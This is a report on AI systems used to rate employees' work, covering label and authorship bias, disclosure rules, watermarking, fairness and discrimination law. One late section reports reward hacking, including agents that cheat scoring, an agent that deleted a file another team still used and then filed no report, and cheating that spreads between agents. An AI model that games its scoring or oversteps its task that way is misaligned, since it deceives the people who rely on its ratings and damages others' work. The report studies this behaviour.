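An author's name can also reach the judge through a filename. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested this with four of his own documents, including an article on junior chess in Wales, a book extract and a sample exam answer. Each had six versions that differed only in the filename: "Document" alone, or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Three current models each scored the writing quality of every version 152 times, on a scale from 0 to 10.

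Popov compared scores under the three AI names with the average score under "Sergey" and the plain filename. GPT-6.1 Sol scored work 0.09 points lower under an AI name and Gemini 4 Argon scored it 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.12 higher. The table combines his published comparisons to give each filename's average score relative to "Sergey", which shows where Claude's apparent preference for AI came from.

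| Judge | Plain filename | "Chen" | AI names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Claude gave documents with AI names the same scores as documents with Sergey's name. It seemed to prefer AI only because it gave lower scores to documents with no name in the filename. A missing name is therefore not necessarily neutral, and an employer that removes names from some employees' files but not others' could introduce a new bias.

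The effects on individual documents were much larger than the averages. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but it scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but it scored the book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude's scores for a single document differed by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename, which is 44% of the gap between the documents it rated highest and lowest.

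Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by models from the same three families. This time all three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points.

With the plain filename, which gave no clue to the author, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini scored its own 0.55 points higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. These differences therefore reflect self-preference or its opposite. The label had a smaller effect. Putting the judge's own name in the filename instead of a rival's raised the score for its own family's text by 0.02 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.16 for Gemini, with no significant difference for Claude.

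In the main experiment, Popov had to paste the filename into the prompt with the text, and Claude's own name in the filename raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up test, Claude opened the exam answer as a file instead, and its own name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. A test of how labels affect a judge's scores may therefore not apply to software that delivers the same work in a different way.

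### Why the two studies differ so much

A shift of 34 percentage points in forced choices and one of 0.1 points out of 10 in scores may be closer than they look, because forced choices can magnify small differences in score. Suppose that a judge's scores for the same report have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, roughly as GPT-6.1 Sol's did, and that an AI label lowers the score by 0.1 points. If two reports are equally good and only one has the AI label, that report will score higher about 32% of the time. Swapping the labels would raise its win rate to about 68%, a shift of 36 percentage points.

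This calculation shows only that the two results are compatible. Many of the literary pairs were probably not equally good, and a model that chooses between two passages may not score each one first. But the calculation suggests that a label effect too small to matter in separate scores could matter a good deal in a ranking of similar employees.

The tasks also differed. Whether a passage captures a literary style is partly a matter of taste, so a label can sway the judge more easily. The literary labels stated who had written each passage, while Popov's filenames only implied it. The judges in the literary study were also models from mid-2025 or earlier. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was by far the most affected by labels, but all 13 were more affected than people were. Nobody has tested both formats on the same texts with the same models, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

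### Do people and AI judges react in the same way?

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, compared how people and AI judges rate health advice. They labeled answers from health professionals and GPT-4o as human-authored or AI-generated, regardless of their real source. Forty people without medical backgrounds and eight language models rated how much they trusted the answers on a five-point scale.

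People rated answers 0.13 points lower when the answers were labeled as AI-written, but 0.23 points higher when GPT-4o had actually written them. All eight models also rated answers as more trustworthy when AI had written them and less trustworthy when they had the AI label. Some of the preference for GPT-4o's answers may have been deserved, but the study had no expert ratings of quality to test this.

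Answers with a meaningless tag scored closer to those labeled human than to those labeled AI, which suggests that the AI label lowered trust more than the human label raised it. Popov's plain filename, however, often lowered scores, so researchers can't assume that judges treat all neutral labels the same way.

Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the answer itself more when it was labeled as AI. Closer reading may catch errors, but it is unfair if only AI-labeled work gets it. Similar reactions occur in workplaces. Most of the 239 software practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written code changes less.

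Sun and colleagues suggest that models may learn this habit from people during training. But the habit isn't universal. In *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People rated the flawed comments higher when they were labelled as written by a human (3.35 out of 5) than by an AI (2.53). Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels. This may be because a fallacy is visible in the text, so the models could rely less on the label.

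The direction of the bias can also depend on how the model is asked. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when given the past performance of both and asked to choose one, they generally chose the algorithm even though it had done worse. An AI system could therefore mark down reports because they are labeled as an agent's and still assign that agent more work than its record justifies.

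### When authors disclose AI help

Most of these labels named either a person or an AI, but many employees use AI for only part of their work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of labels on 150 papers submitted to the 2027 ICLR conference, which requires every author to describe how they used AI. The team replaced each paper's description with standard statements and left the rest of the paper unchanged. Six AI reviewers rated each version from 0 to 10. One of them, Jev, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

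The table shows how each statement changed the average rating, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The reviewers gave these ratings without writing a review first.

| AI reviewer | AI polished the writing | AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the text | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
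| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

None of the six reviewers significantly penalized AI help with writing, and the four that also read statements about help with code or research did not significantly penalize those either. Only Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon significantly penalized the agent statement. All six penalized the statement that AI had produced the paper alone, but that was also the only statement describing AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the content. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash to write a review before rating the paper reduced its penalty from 4.12 points to 0.51.

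Gemini 4 Argon's penalty for the agent statement was more than twice its penalty for an AI name in Popov's first test. A sentence describing what the AI did may affect the rating more than a filename does, but the documents and rating forms also differed.

Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, with one AI reviewer making every decision. They switched the statement on one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement. Some papers would have been rejected on a second reading anyway, because the reviewers were not fully consistent. The statement caused Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reject a further 18% of the accepted papers and Gemini 4 Argon a further 16%. Sonnet's average penalty was less than half of Argon's, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to how many decisions it changes. If an employer gives bonuses to a fixed share of its staff, a small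 penalty could likewise change who gets one.

### Hiding or showing who did the work

The judge's style preferences affect its ratings even when an employer hides who wrote the work, and showing authorship adds the effect of the label. Suppose experts would give four market reports the same score, 3.6 out of 5, but the judge adds 0.4 points for AI-written prose and subtracts 0.3 points for an AI label.

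| Who wrote the report | Judge told it was a person | Judge told it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| AI | 4.0 | 3.7 |

If the judge sees no labels and treats every report as a person's, AI-written reports get 4.0 and human ones 3.6. With true labels, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points (3.7 against 3.6). The gap is small because two errors offset each other, but the employer might conclude that the judge is almost fair. The label effect can vary between documents, as it did for Popov, so the errors may cancel out on average and still distort individual ratings.

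Labels also depend on what employees disclose. Suppose that these four reports came from three employees and an AI agent:

- Ben writes his report unaided and says so. He gets 3.6.
- Ana writes her own report, has a chatbot check the grammar and discloses it. If the judge treats this as an AI label, she gets 3.3.
- Carl has a chatbot write his entire report and says nothing. He gets 4.0.
- The AI agent's report has a true label and gets 3.7.

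The reports are equally good, but Carl finishes first by hiding his use of AI and Ana finishes last after disclosing hers. Hiding authorship from the judge would raise Ana's score to 3.6, level with Ben's, but Carl and the agent would still be 0.4 points ahead.

The judge won't necessarily penalize Ana. The AI reviewers in the ICLR study did not significantly penalize help with writing, and the people in Nahar and colleagues' study treated work labeled "human with AI assistance" much like work labeled "human". But those labels described the AI's role. If the employer's form has only an "AI used" box, the judge can't tell whether AI checked Ana's grammar or wrote her whole report.

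There are also good reasons to record who did what. A blind score measures the quality of a report but not how much of it was Ana's own work, and her employer may need to know both. Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could keep requiring AI-use statements without showing them to the AI reviewer. An employer could similarly keep the disclosure in a separate record for a human manager, although the label may affect the manager's judgment too.

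### How the judge can find out anyway

A judge may still be able to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a report after the author's name is removed from the top. The filename might include "ChatGPT", the account name might be "support-bot-3", or the judge might receive the document's metadata (the information stored with a file, such as its author and the program that created it) along with the text. Timestamps can also reveal that an AI did the work, for example if they show that a ten-page report was written in 40 seconds.

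Another possible clue to who did the work comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, while older systems had until December 2. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

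The marking duty falls on the provider of the AI system, not on an employee who uses it to write a report. A separate rule requires people to disclose some AI-generated text openly, but according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, it generally covers only text published to inform the public on certain topics of public interest. The rule doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. So an ordinary internal report needs no visible label under this rule.

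An invisible mark in the text is unlikely to influence an AI judge by itself. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) describes Anthropic's method, which slightly changes Claude's choice of words without adding hidden characters. Readers cannot tell the difference, and an AI judge that reads only the words probably can't either. The mark would matter if the employer's software ran a detector and put the result in the judge's prompt. Files can be more revealing because, as the United Nations University notes, Claude also attaches signed metadata to image files such as PNGs and JPGs, and evaluation software might pass that metadata to the judge.

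A detector would also give the judge a crude label, because it estimates the likelihood that Claude helped write a text but can't show whether Claude supplied the ideas or only edited the prose. If Claude had rewritten Ana's draft for clarity, her report could trigger the same alert as the agent's. The mark doesn't identify a person or organization, so it couldn't show who had asked for the text.

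In customer support, it is particularly hard to hide from the judge who did the work, because the AI Act also requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. An AI agent's transcript may therefore open with an announcement that the agent is an AI. The employer would have to delete this announcement and any later clues, such as a customer asking to speak to a human.

Popov suggests scrambling the metadata before the judge sees the work. Giving every file the same kind of neutral name would also avoid rewarding employees whose names happen to appear. Neither step removes clues in the writing, so a judge might still guess that AI wrote a report and mark it down as if the report were labeled.

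## When a preference for AI-made work is unfair to people

An AI judge can be wrong without being unfair to anyone. If it gives every report half a point too much, no employee loses a bonus to a colleague. The claim that an AI-favoring bias is unfair to people needs a further argument, which can rest on four premises:

1. Ratings affect people's pay, promotions and job security.
2. The judge scores a person's work lower than equally good AI-made work.
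3. The difference comes from features that don't matter for the job.
4. The person can't avoid the lower score at a reasonable cost.

If all four conditions hold, an employee loses something important for a reason unrelated to how well they did the job, and could have done little to prevent it. The rating therefore wrongs them. The employer is responsible because it chose the judge and acted on the score, and it is more at fault if it knew about the bias or could easily have tested for it.

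Each premise can be disputed. Most of the evidence for the bias also comes from hiring, peer review and writing tasks rather than live performance reviews, so the argument may not hold in every workplace.

### What follows from a low score

A rating does little harm if a supervisor uses it only to plan training, but many ratings have larger consequences. Roughly half of the managers in Resume Builder's survey said they used AI to determine raises. However, there is no documented case of an employer setting pay or cutting jobs by ranking its staff against AI agents. For now, unfair ratings are more likely to harm employees who write without AI and compete with colleagues who use it.

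Small losses can also grow. For example, an employee with a low rating may not be given the difficult tasks that would improve their record. Laurito and colleagues draw on research into racial discrimination, where one setback leads to others.

Economists disagree about whether markets correct this kind of bias. Laurito and colleagues cite Gary Becker's argument that, under perfect competition, the effect of biased employers disappears over time. In later models, frictions in the job market allow the bias to persist. AI judges could add another obstacle, because when an employee leaves one biased employer, the next may use the same model.

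### Merit that people miss

Researchers identify an AI-favoring bias by comparing an AI judge's choices with people's, so the finding depends on the people being right. In the 2024 version of their study, Laurito and colleagues conceded that language models might be "superhuman" shoppers, able to notice signs of quality that humans miss. The idea is reasonable, since chess programs win with moves that strong players would have dismissed.

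In the published version, Laurito and colleagues answer that human preferences set a plausible upper limit on how much information about quality the writing style contains. If polished prose were a reliable sign of a good product, people should respond to it too. This assumption is weakest in fields where the AI judge knows more than the people in the comparison.

An employer can test the objection by checking results. Suppose that in 100 cases, an AI judge and a panel of experts disagree about which of two sales forecasts is better. A year later, the employer checks which forecasts came closer to actual sales. If the judge's choices were closer in 70 cases, the experts had missed something, but if they were closer in only 30, the experts were right to disagree.

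Some of the AI judges' errors are hard to explain as recognition of quality that people missed. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave high marks for the use of legal provisions, some of which did not exist. But an employer that has never checked results can't rule out that its own AI judge prefers AI-made work because that work is better.

### Style as part of the job

A clear report saves its readers time, so a judge that rewards clarity may be rewarding good work. Whether a style feature is relevant depends on what the people using the work need from it. For example, persuasive wording is part of a copywriter's job, but it adds nothing to a technician's repair log.

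Laurito and colleagues make a similar distinction between their experiments. The style of a product ad reveals little about the product's quality, but the style of an abstract may be a fair sample of how the whole paper reads, so it gives a judge more reason to prefer one paper to another.

An evaluator can give style too much weight even where style matters. Suppose a scoring guide gives 10 points for writing and 90 for analysis. Ana's report and an AI agent's report contain equally good analysis, but the agent's is better written.

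| | Ana | Agent, fair score | Agent, biased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (out of 10) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Analysis (out of 90) | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 76 | 79 | 89 |

The agent deserves 3 points of its lead because style is part of quality. That argument doesn't justify the other 10 points, which come from a halo effect, in which good prose makes the judge think better of the content. Laurito and colleagues consider a halo effect the most plausible explanation for some of their results.

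### Human managers are biased too

An employer who doesn't use an AI judge will usually rely on a manager, who has prejudices too. If a manager would have marked Ana down by 0.8 points for no good reason and the AI judge marks her down by 0.4, she is better off with the AI judge.

That comparison is a good reason to prefer the AI judge, but it doesn't make the 0.4 points deserved. If the employer could have removed most of the remaining bias at little cost, Ana can still reasonably complain that it didn't.

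Ten managers will have different prejudices, so an employee with a hostile manager can try to transfer to another team. A company that scores everyone with one model exposes everyone to the same bias, and a transfer doesn't help. But the company can test that model thousands of times and correct it for the whole workforce, which it can't do with ten managers.

### Using AI to keep up, and the "gate tax"

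The simplest reply to Ana is that she should use AI herself. If a chatbot can give her report the style the judge rewards, she can avoid the lower score.

Laurito and colleagues object to the "gate tax", the price of using AI models to avoid an AI judge's bias against human work, for three reasons. It shuts out people who can't or won't pay for the best models, which widens the existing gap in access to technology. It is unfair to those who do pay, because they are paying to escape a fault in someone else's software. And it wastes resources, because the spending only makes up for the judge's error.

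The size of the tax depends on the workplace. Suppose a writing assistant costs $240 a year and Ana spends 15 minutes a day running her text through it and checking the result. Over 230 working days, she spends more than 57 hours on this, and that time is probably worth more than the subscription. If her employer pays for the tool and lets her use it during working hours, the employer bears almost all the cost of its own biased judge, and the objection is much stronger.

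People can't always avoid the bias by paying for AI writing tools. Some employees handle confidential material that they can't put into a chatbot. Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents, or companies with their own private models, have exclusive access to the best writing systems.

Using AI can also damage an employee's reputation. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this with 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred photographs into categories such as "bear" or "truck". After each choice, they saw an AI recommendation and, if it differed from their answer, could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist then scored each worker, and the scores affected who was offered a second job at double the pay.

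For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this. The table shows how the two groups behaved.

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
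| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers relied on AI less, and their work got worse. They were not just hiding their reliance, since the software recorded every switch. The specialist's instructions were to consider only who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so the workers had no stated reason to fear a penalty. Telling the workers that the specialist already knew about their strong records made no difference.

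Their fear had some basis in how they judged others. Almog asked returning workers to score 20 colleagues. Part of each worker's pay depended on the later accuracy of one colleague, who was more likely to be someone they had scored highly. The workers added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use. Switching to the AI's answer three times therefore lowered a colleague's score slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

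Almog's model shows how much damage such a penalty could do. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever they are less sure of their own answer than of the AI's:

Switch if own confidence < AI's accuracy − penalty

Here the penalty is the points lost for AI use divided by the points gained for accuracy. With no penalty, a worker should switch whenever their confidence is below 85%. With a penalty of 0.36, the threshold falls to 49%, so a worker who was 60% sure of an answer would keep it even though the AI was more likely to be right. Switching actually fell from 64% to 56%, which suggests that most workers reacted less strongly than this.

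Almog also cites a study in which physicians judged colleagues who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills. An AI judge could therefore rate Ana lower if she writes unaided, and she could lose her manager's respect if she uses AI. Almog's experiment used image sorting, not writing, but it involved real employment decisions, so it is closer to a workplace review than most of the evidence on AI judges.

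### Can people as a class suffer discrimination?

Discrimination usually means treating one group of people worse than another. An AI judge that favors AI agents disadvantages people in general, even if no group of people benefits.

Laurito and colleagues define discrimination narrowly, as a consequential pattern of choices that tracks who the candidates are but nothing else relevant to the choice. On this definition, people as a class can suffer discrimination, even though the class includes everyone.

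*Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) defines speciesist bias just as broadly, as discrimination based on species membership. The language models in the study strongly preferred saving one human to saving several animals, but the preference disappeared when the humans and animals had matching cognitive capacities. This suggests the models were responding more to capacity than to species. An AI judge can be tested the same way, by comparing its ratings of human and AI-made work of equal quality.

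People who use AI can escape part of a bias against human writing, so the bias doesn't affect everyone equally. Laurito and colleagues can't tell whether their judges had a distinct bias against human prose or a familiar bias against marginalized groups, triggered by signs of identity in the writing. If it was the familiar kind, the people it hurts most may also have the least access to good AI tools.

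The word "discrimination" matters less for fairness than it does in law, which generally protects people by traits such as race or sex. Ana's complaint is that she lost a bonus for a reason unrelated to her work, and it is just as strong if her colleagues lost theirs too.

### Can a low score wrong an AI agent?

An AI judge can also underrate an AI agent, for example by marking down a good report because it is labeled as AI-made. On most views, only something with interests can be wronged, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has them. Even if an agent has interests, it is unclear how a low score would harm them. The agent has no salary to lose, and it may not matter to it if its employer gives the work to another model.

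People can still be harmed when an agent's rating is too low. The company that supplies the agent could lose a contract, and an employee whose appraisal depends on the agent's performance, as at Lendi, could lose a bonus. An employer therefore has reason to correct ratings that are too low as well as those that are too high, whatever the agent's moral status.

### A plain memo and a polished one

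Suppose Ana writes a plain memo correctly warning that a contract expires on Friday. An AI agent writes a polished memo that gives the wrong date, and the AI judge prefers the agent's. The argument requires only that Ana's work be as good as the agent's, but hers was better, so her complaint is stronger.

If the judge had the contract and still chose the wrong memo, it failed at its task. If it had only the two memos, no evaluator could have known which date was right, and the employer was at fault for asking the judge to rate accuracy without giving it the facts it needed.

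The employer can check whether style decided the result by giving both memos the same polish and asking the judge again. If the judge no longer prefers the agent's memo, style decided the first result. This is a realistic danger, since invented citations and jargon led Claude Opus 4.6 to choose wrong answers about a fifth of the time in a test by Yin and colleagues.

### An agent with ten times the output

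Now suppose Ana writes 4 market reports a week and the agent writes 40. Nearly all of Ana's are usable, compared with 24 of the agent's. Each of the agent's reports takes an hour to check, so checking all 40 takes one person a full working week. The agent and its checker still produce about six times as many usable reports as Ana.

An employer that gives routine reports to the agent for this reason may be acting harshly, but the rating is not biased, because output matters for the job. The argument does not protect people from losing a fair comparison. Any duty to retrain Ana or help her find other work would need a different justification.

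Using the same comparison to set Ana's bonus is harder to defend. A bonus is supposed to reward how well she did her job, and no person could write 40 reports a week. It would be better to compare her with other people doing similar work.

High output can also mislead the judge. Suppose the agent writes ten drafts of each report and submits the one the judge scores highest, while Ana writes only one draft and gets no such boost. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the agent's average. If only half of the variation in scores reflects quality, only half of that gain is an improvement in quality.

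### The person who corrects the agent

Some employees spend their days finding and fixing an AI agent's mistakes. Zackrison (2026) argues in *When AI makes your best employee look average on paper* that these employees can look unproductive even though they protect the company. A colleague who passes the agent's work along unchecked produces more, and the errors may not surface for months. The article is a newspaper commentary without data, but the problem follows from the way many employers keep records.

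Suppose a person repairs an agent's reports, but the software credits each finished report to the agent. Even an unbiased judge would then rate them wrongly, because it would see good reports from the agent and nothing from the person. Correcting the judge's preferences in prose would not help, since the unfairness comes from the record.

One remedy is to score the work before and after the correction. If the agent's drafts average 2.8 out of 5 and the corrected versions average 4.2, the employee added an average of 1.4 points per report. These scores still leave out some of the work that Zackrison describes, such as taking angry calls that the agent can't handle. They also leave out reporting a fault precisely enough that someone can fix it for every later case.

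Zackrison adds that managers often assume the person was wrong when a person and an AI agent disagree. They may therefore make an employee who overrules the agent prove each correction, without requiring proof of the agent's original answer.

### Dividing credit for joint work

In a monday.com survey reported by AsiaOne, 63% of 200 senior managers in Singapore said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. Most had already changed how they evaluate staff, and of those, 75% rewarded frequent AI use, while 63% gave more weight to critical thinking. Rewarding frequent use is hard to justify because using AI more often doesn't necessarily improve the result.

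The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is a principled way to divide credit. It gives each contributor the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose Ana working alone would produce a report worth 60 points and the agent alone would produce one worth 50, but together they produce one worth 90.

| Who starts | Ana adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
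| Ana | 60 | 30 |
| Agent | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

Ana gets credit for 50 points and the agent for 40. The calculation is simple, but the employer rarely knows what either would have produced alone.

The employer may not need to divide the credit to decide Ana's pay. It could compare her with colleagues who use the same agent. If their reports average 80 points and hers average 90, the 10 extra points are probably due to her. The comparison is fair only if everyone has an equally good agent. Zackrison warns that a well-tuned agent makes the person working with it look better and a faulty one makes them look worse.

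monday.com's Singapore manager, Chris Jordan, suggests judging people by their decisions: who defined the problem, who challenged the AI's output and who made the final call. Employers would have to record these decisions as the work happens. monday.com sells software for tracking work, so it has an interest in that advice, but the records would help with each of the last two cases.

### Agents that score well by cheating

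An AI agent can also earn a high score without doing the job, by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. Researchers call this reward hacking. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often agents do it in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

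The table gives some of the results as of December 2026. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and most of the others come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
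| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating, so an agent may cheat more or less often in a real office. Still, cheating rates vary enough between models that whether an agent's ratings are meaningful could depend on which model it uses.

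A model that cheats can outrank an honest employee who solves more tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined the performance of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A person who honestly solved 35% would rank below the average model on tasks passed, but above it on tasks solved without cheating. Ranking them by tasks passed would be unfair even without any bias in favor of AI, because the scoring system rewards conduct that would get an employee into trouble.

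Instructions reduce cheating, but not reliably. Kouremetis found that the strictest warning cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability tests.

One accepted cheat can also spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An employer that finds one inflated score should therefore suspect the scores of other agents that saw the same work.

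### How people work for an AI judge

People also change their behavior when they know that an AI will judge them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 everyday photographs. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the rest that a person would. The criteria for both groups were that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Workers earned a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30% for its photograph.

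Both ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions on a scale from 0 to 9.

| | Workers expecting a person | Workers expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

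Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time. They were also 9.7 percentage points more likely to paste text, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of using an outside tool, though not necessarily an AI.

The evidence that quality fell is less clear. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the workers who expected it to grade them, but the students gave those workers grades that were 0.10 points higher. The students also gave about 1 more point for every 100 characters, so the extra 22 characters should have raised the grades by about 0.22 points. The students therefore graded these captions about 0.12 points lower than other captions of the same length.

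Motivation might explain the lower quality. Workers said they would feel happier about a high score from a person than from ChatGPT (4.41 versus 4.09 out of 5), regardless of the money. Pasting doesn't explain it, because the students preferred captions with pasted text.

Comparing people with AI agents is harder if employees put less care into each sentence because an AI will read it. A lower score may then be accurate, but the employer's decision to use an AI judge helped cause it. The experiment used short captions and GPT-4o, an old model, so the effect on employees with long careers at stake could be larger or smaller.

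Employers have a strong reason to use AI judges anyway. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the students.

### Do people consider AI ratings fair?

Findings differ on whether people consider AI evaluations fair, partly because the studies cover different decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which employees considered AI performance evaluations fairer and more accurate than the average manager's. For hiring, *Rejected by an AI?* cites earlier findings that people see AI as comparatively unfair. Almog and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mok, Nanda and Anderson in which people considered assessments by an algorithm less fair than identical assessments by humans.

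Experience with AI managers may also affect whether people see them as fair. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a field experiment in which online workers reported similar levels of fairness and motivation under AI and human managers. But people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also cites five experiments in which people under an AI manager felt they had lower status. Someone could therefore accept a rating as fair and still resent its source.

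In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students read descriptions of three kinds of assessment and rated AI as fairer than a teacher in all of them. The gap was largest for feedback during a course, where AI scored 5.40 and a teacher scored 4.78. These situations were imagined, and a grade doesn't affect a student's income the way a rating affects an employee's.

When people explain why they trust AI, they often say it has no feelings about them. Across six experiments, *For Me or Against Me?* found that people considered an unfavorable decision fairer when it came from AI than from a human, because they saw AI as unemotional. Telling them about AI's biases weakened this effect.

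These studies compared AI evaluators with human ones. They don't show how employees would feel about an evaluator that ranked them below an AI agent, though the last result suggests employees would trust it less if they knew it favored AI.

A rating can be unfair even when people believe it is fair. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* lists qualities that lead people to see a procedure as fair, including consistency, accurate information, freedom from bias and a way to correct mistakes. When an AI judge uses the same scoring guide for everyone, employees can see that consistency but not any bias in how the judge applies the guide. The people it underrates may therefore accept their scores without appealing.

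## When a skewed rating becomes unlawful discrimination

An employer can treat Ana unfairly without breaking the law. Most American employees work at will, so an employer can generally fire them or deny them a raise for a bad reason or for none. Discrimination law makes exceptions for particular traits, but writing without AI is not one of them. To challenge a biased AI judge, Ana would usually have to show that it harms a protected group more than others. Most of the experiments that might support her tested hiring and writing tasks, and the leading lawsuit concerns job applicants, not performance reviews.

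### Why "human" is not a protected characteristic

Being human is not a protected characteristic under US federal, UK or EU laws against employment discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute, forbids discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Separate federal laws protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, and EU directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

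An AI agent also can't serve as a comparator, meaning a colleague in a similar position, outside the employee's protected group, whom the employer treated better. Title VII defines an employee as an individual employed by an employer, and software has no race, sex or age. A woman who loses a bonus to an agent therefore can't cite the agent as a man whom her employer treated better. If her employer ranked only its female staff against agents, she would have a claim, but her comparators would be the men who weren't ranked that way.

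The legal scholar Sandra Wachter described a broader version of this gap in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). Algorithms sort people into groups that no statute protects, such as dog owners, and can deny them opportunities for reasons they can't see or control. Employees who write unaided are a group of this kind. Current law mostly doesn't cover such groups, and Wachter argues for extending it to them.

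### The indirect route

US law also restricts some practices that treat everyone alike. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. American lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and the British and European equivalent is indirect discrimination.

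An employer could discriminate unlawfully by promoting people based on scores from an AI judge that rewards AI-like prose. The case is probably strongest for national origin, because an AI model scored some second-language writers lower than others whom examiners had placed in the same band. Long-standing federal regulations also count the linguistic characteristics of a national-origin group as part of national origin. The evidence on dialect and hedging gives weaker support to claims based on race or sex. A claim based on age would depend on whether older employees at the workplace used AI writing tools less than younger ones.

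The bias could also help a protected group. If second-language writers use chatbots to polish their reports more often than their colleagues do, an AI judge that prefers AI-written prose may raise their ratings. The experiments can't show which effect is larger in a given company, so a discrimination claim would need the company's own figures.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

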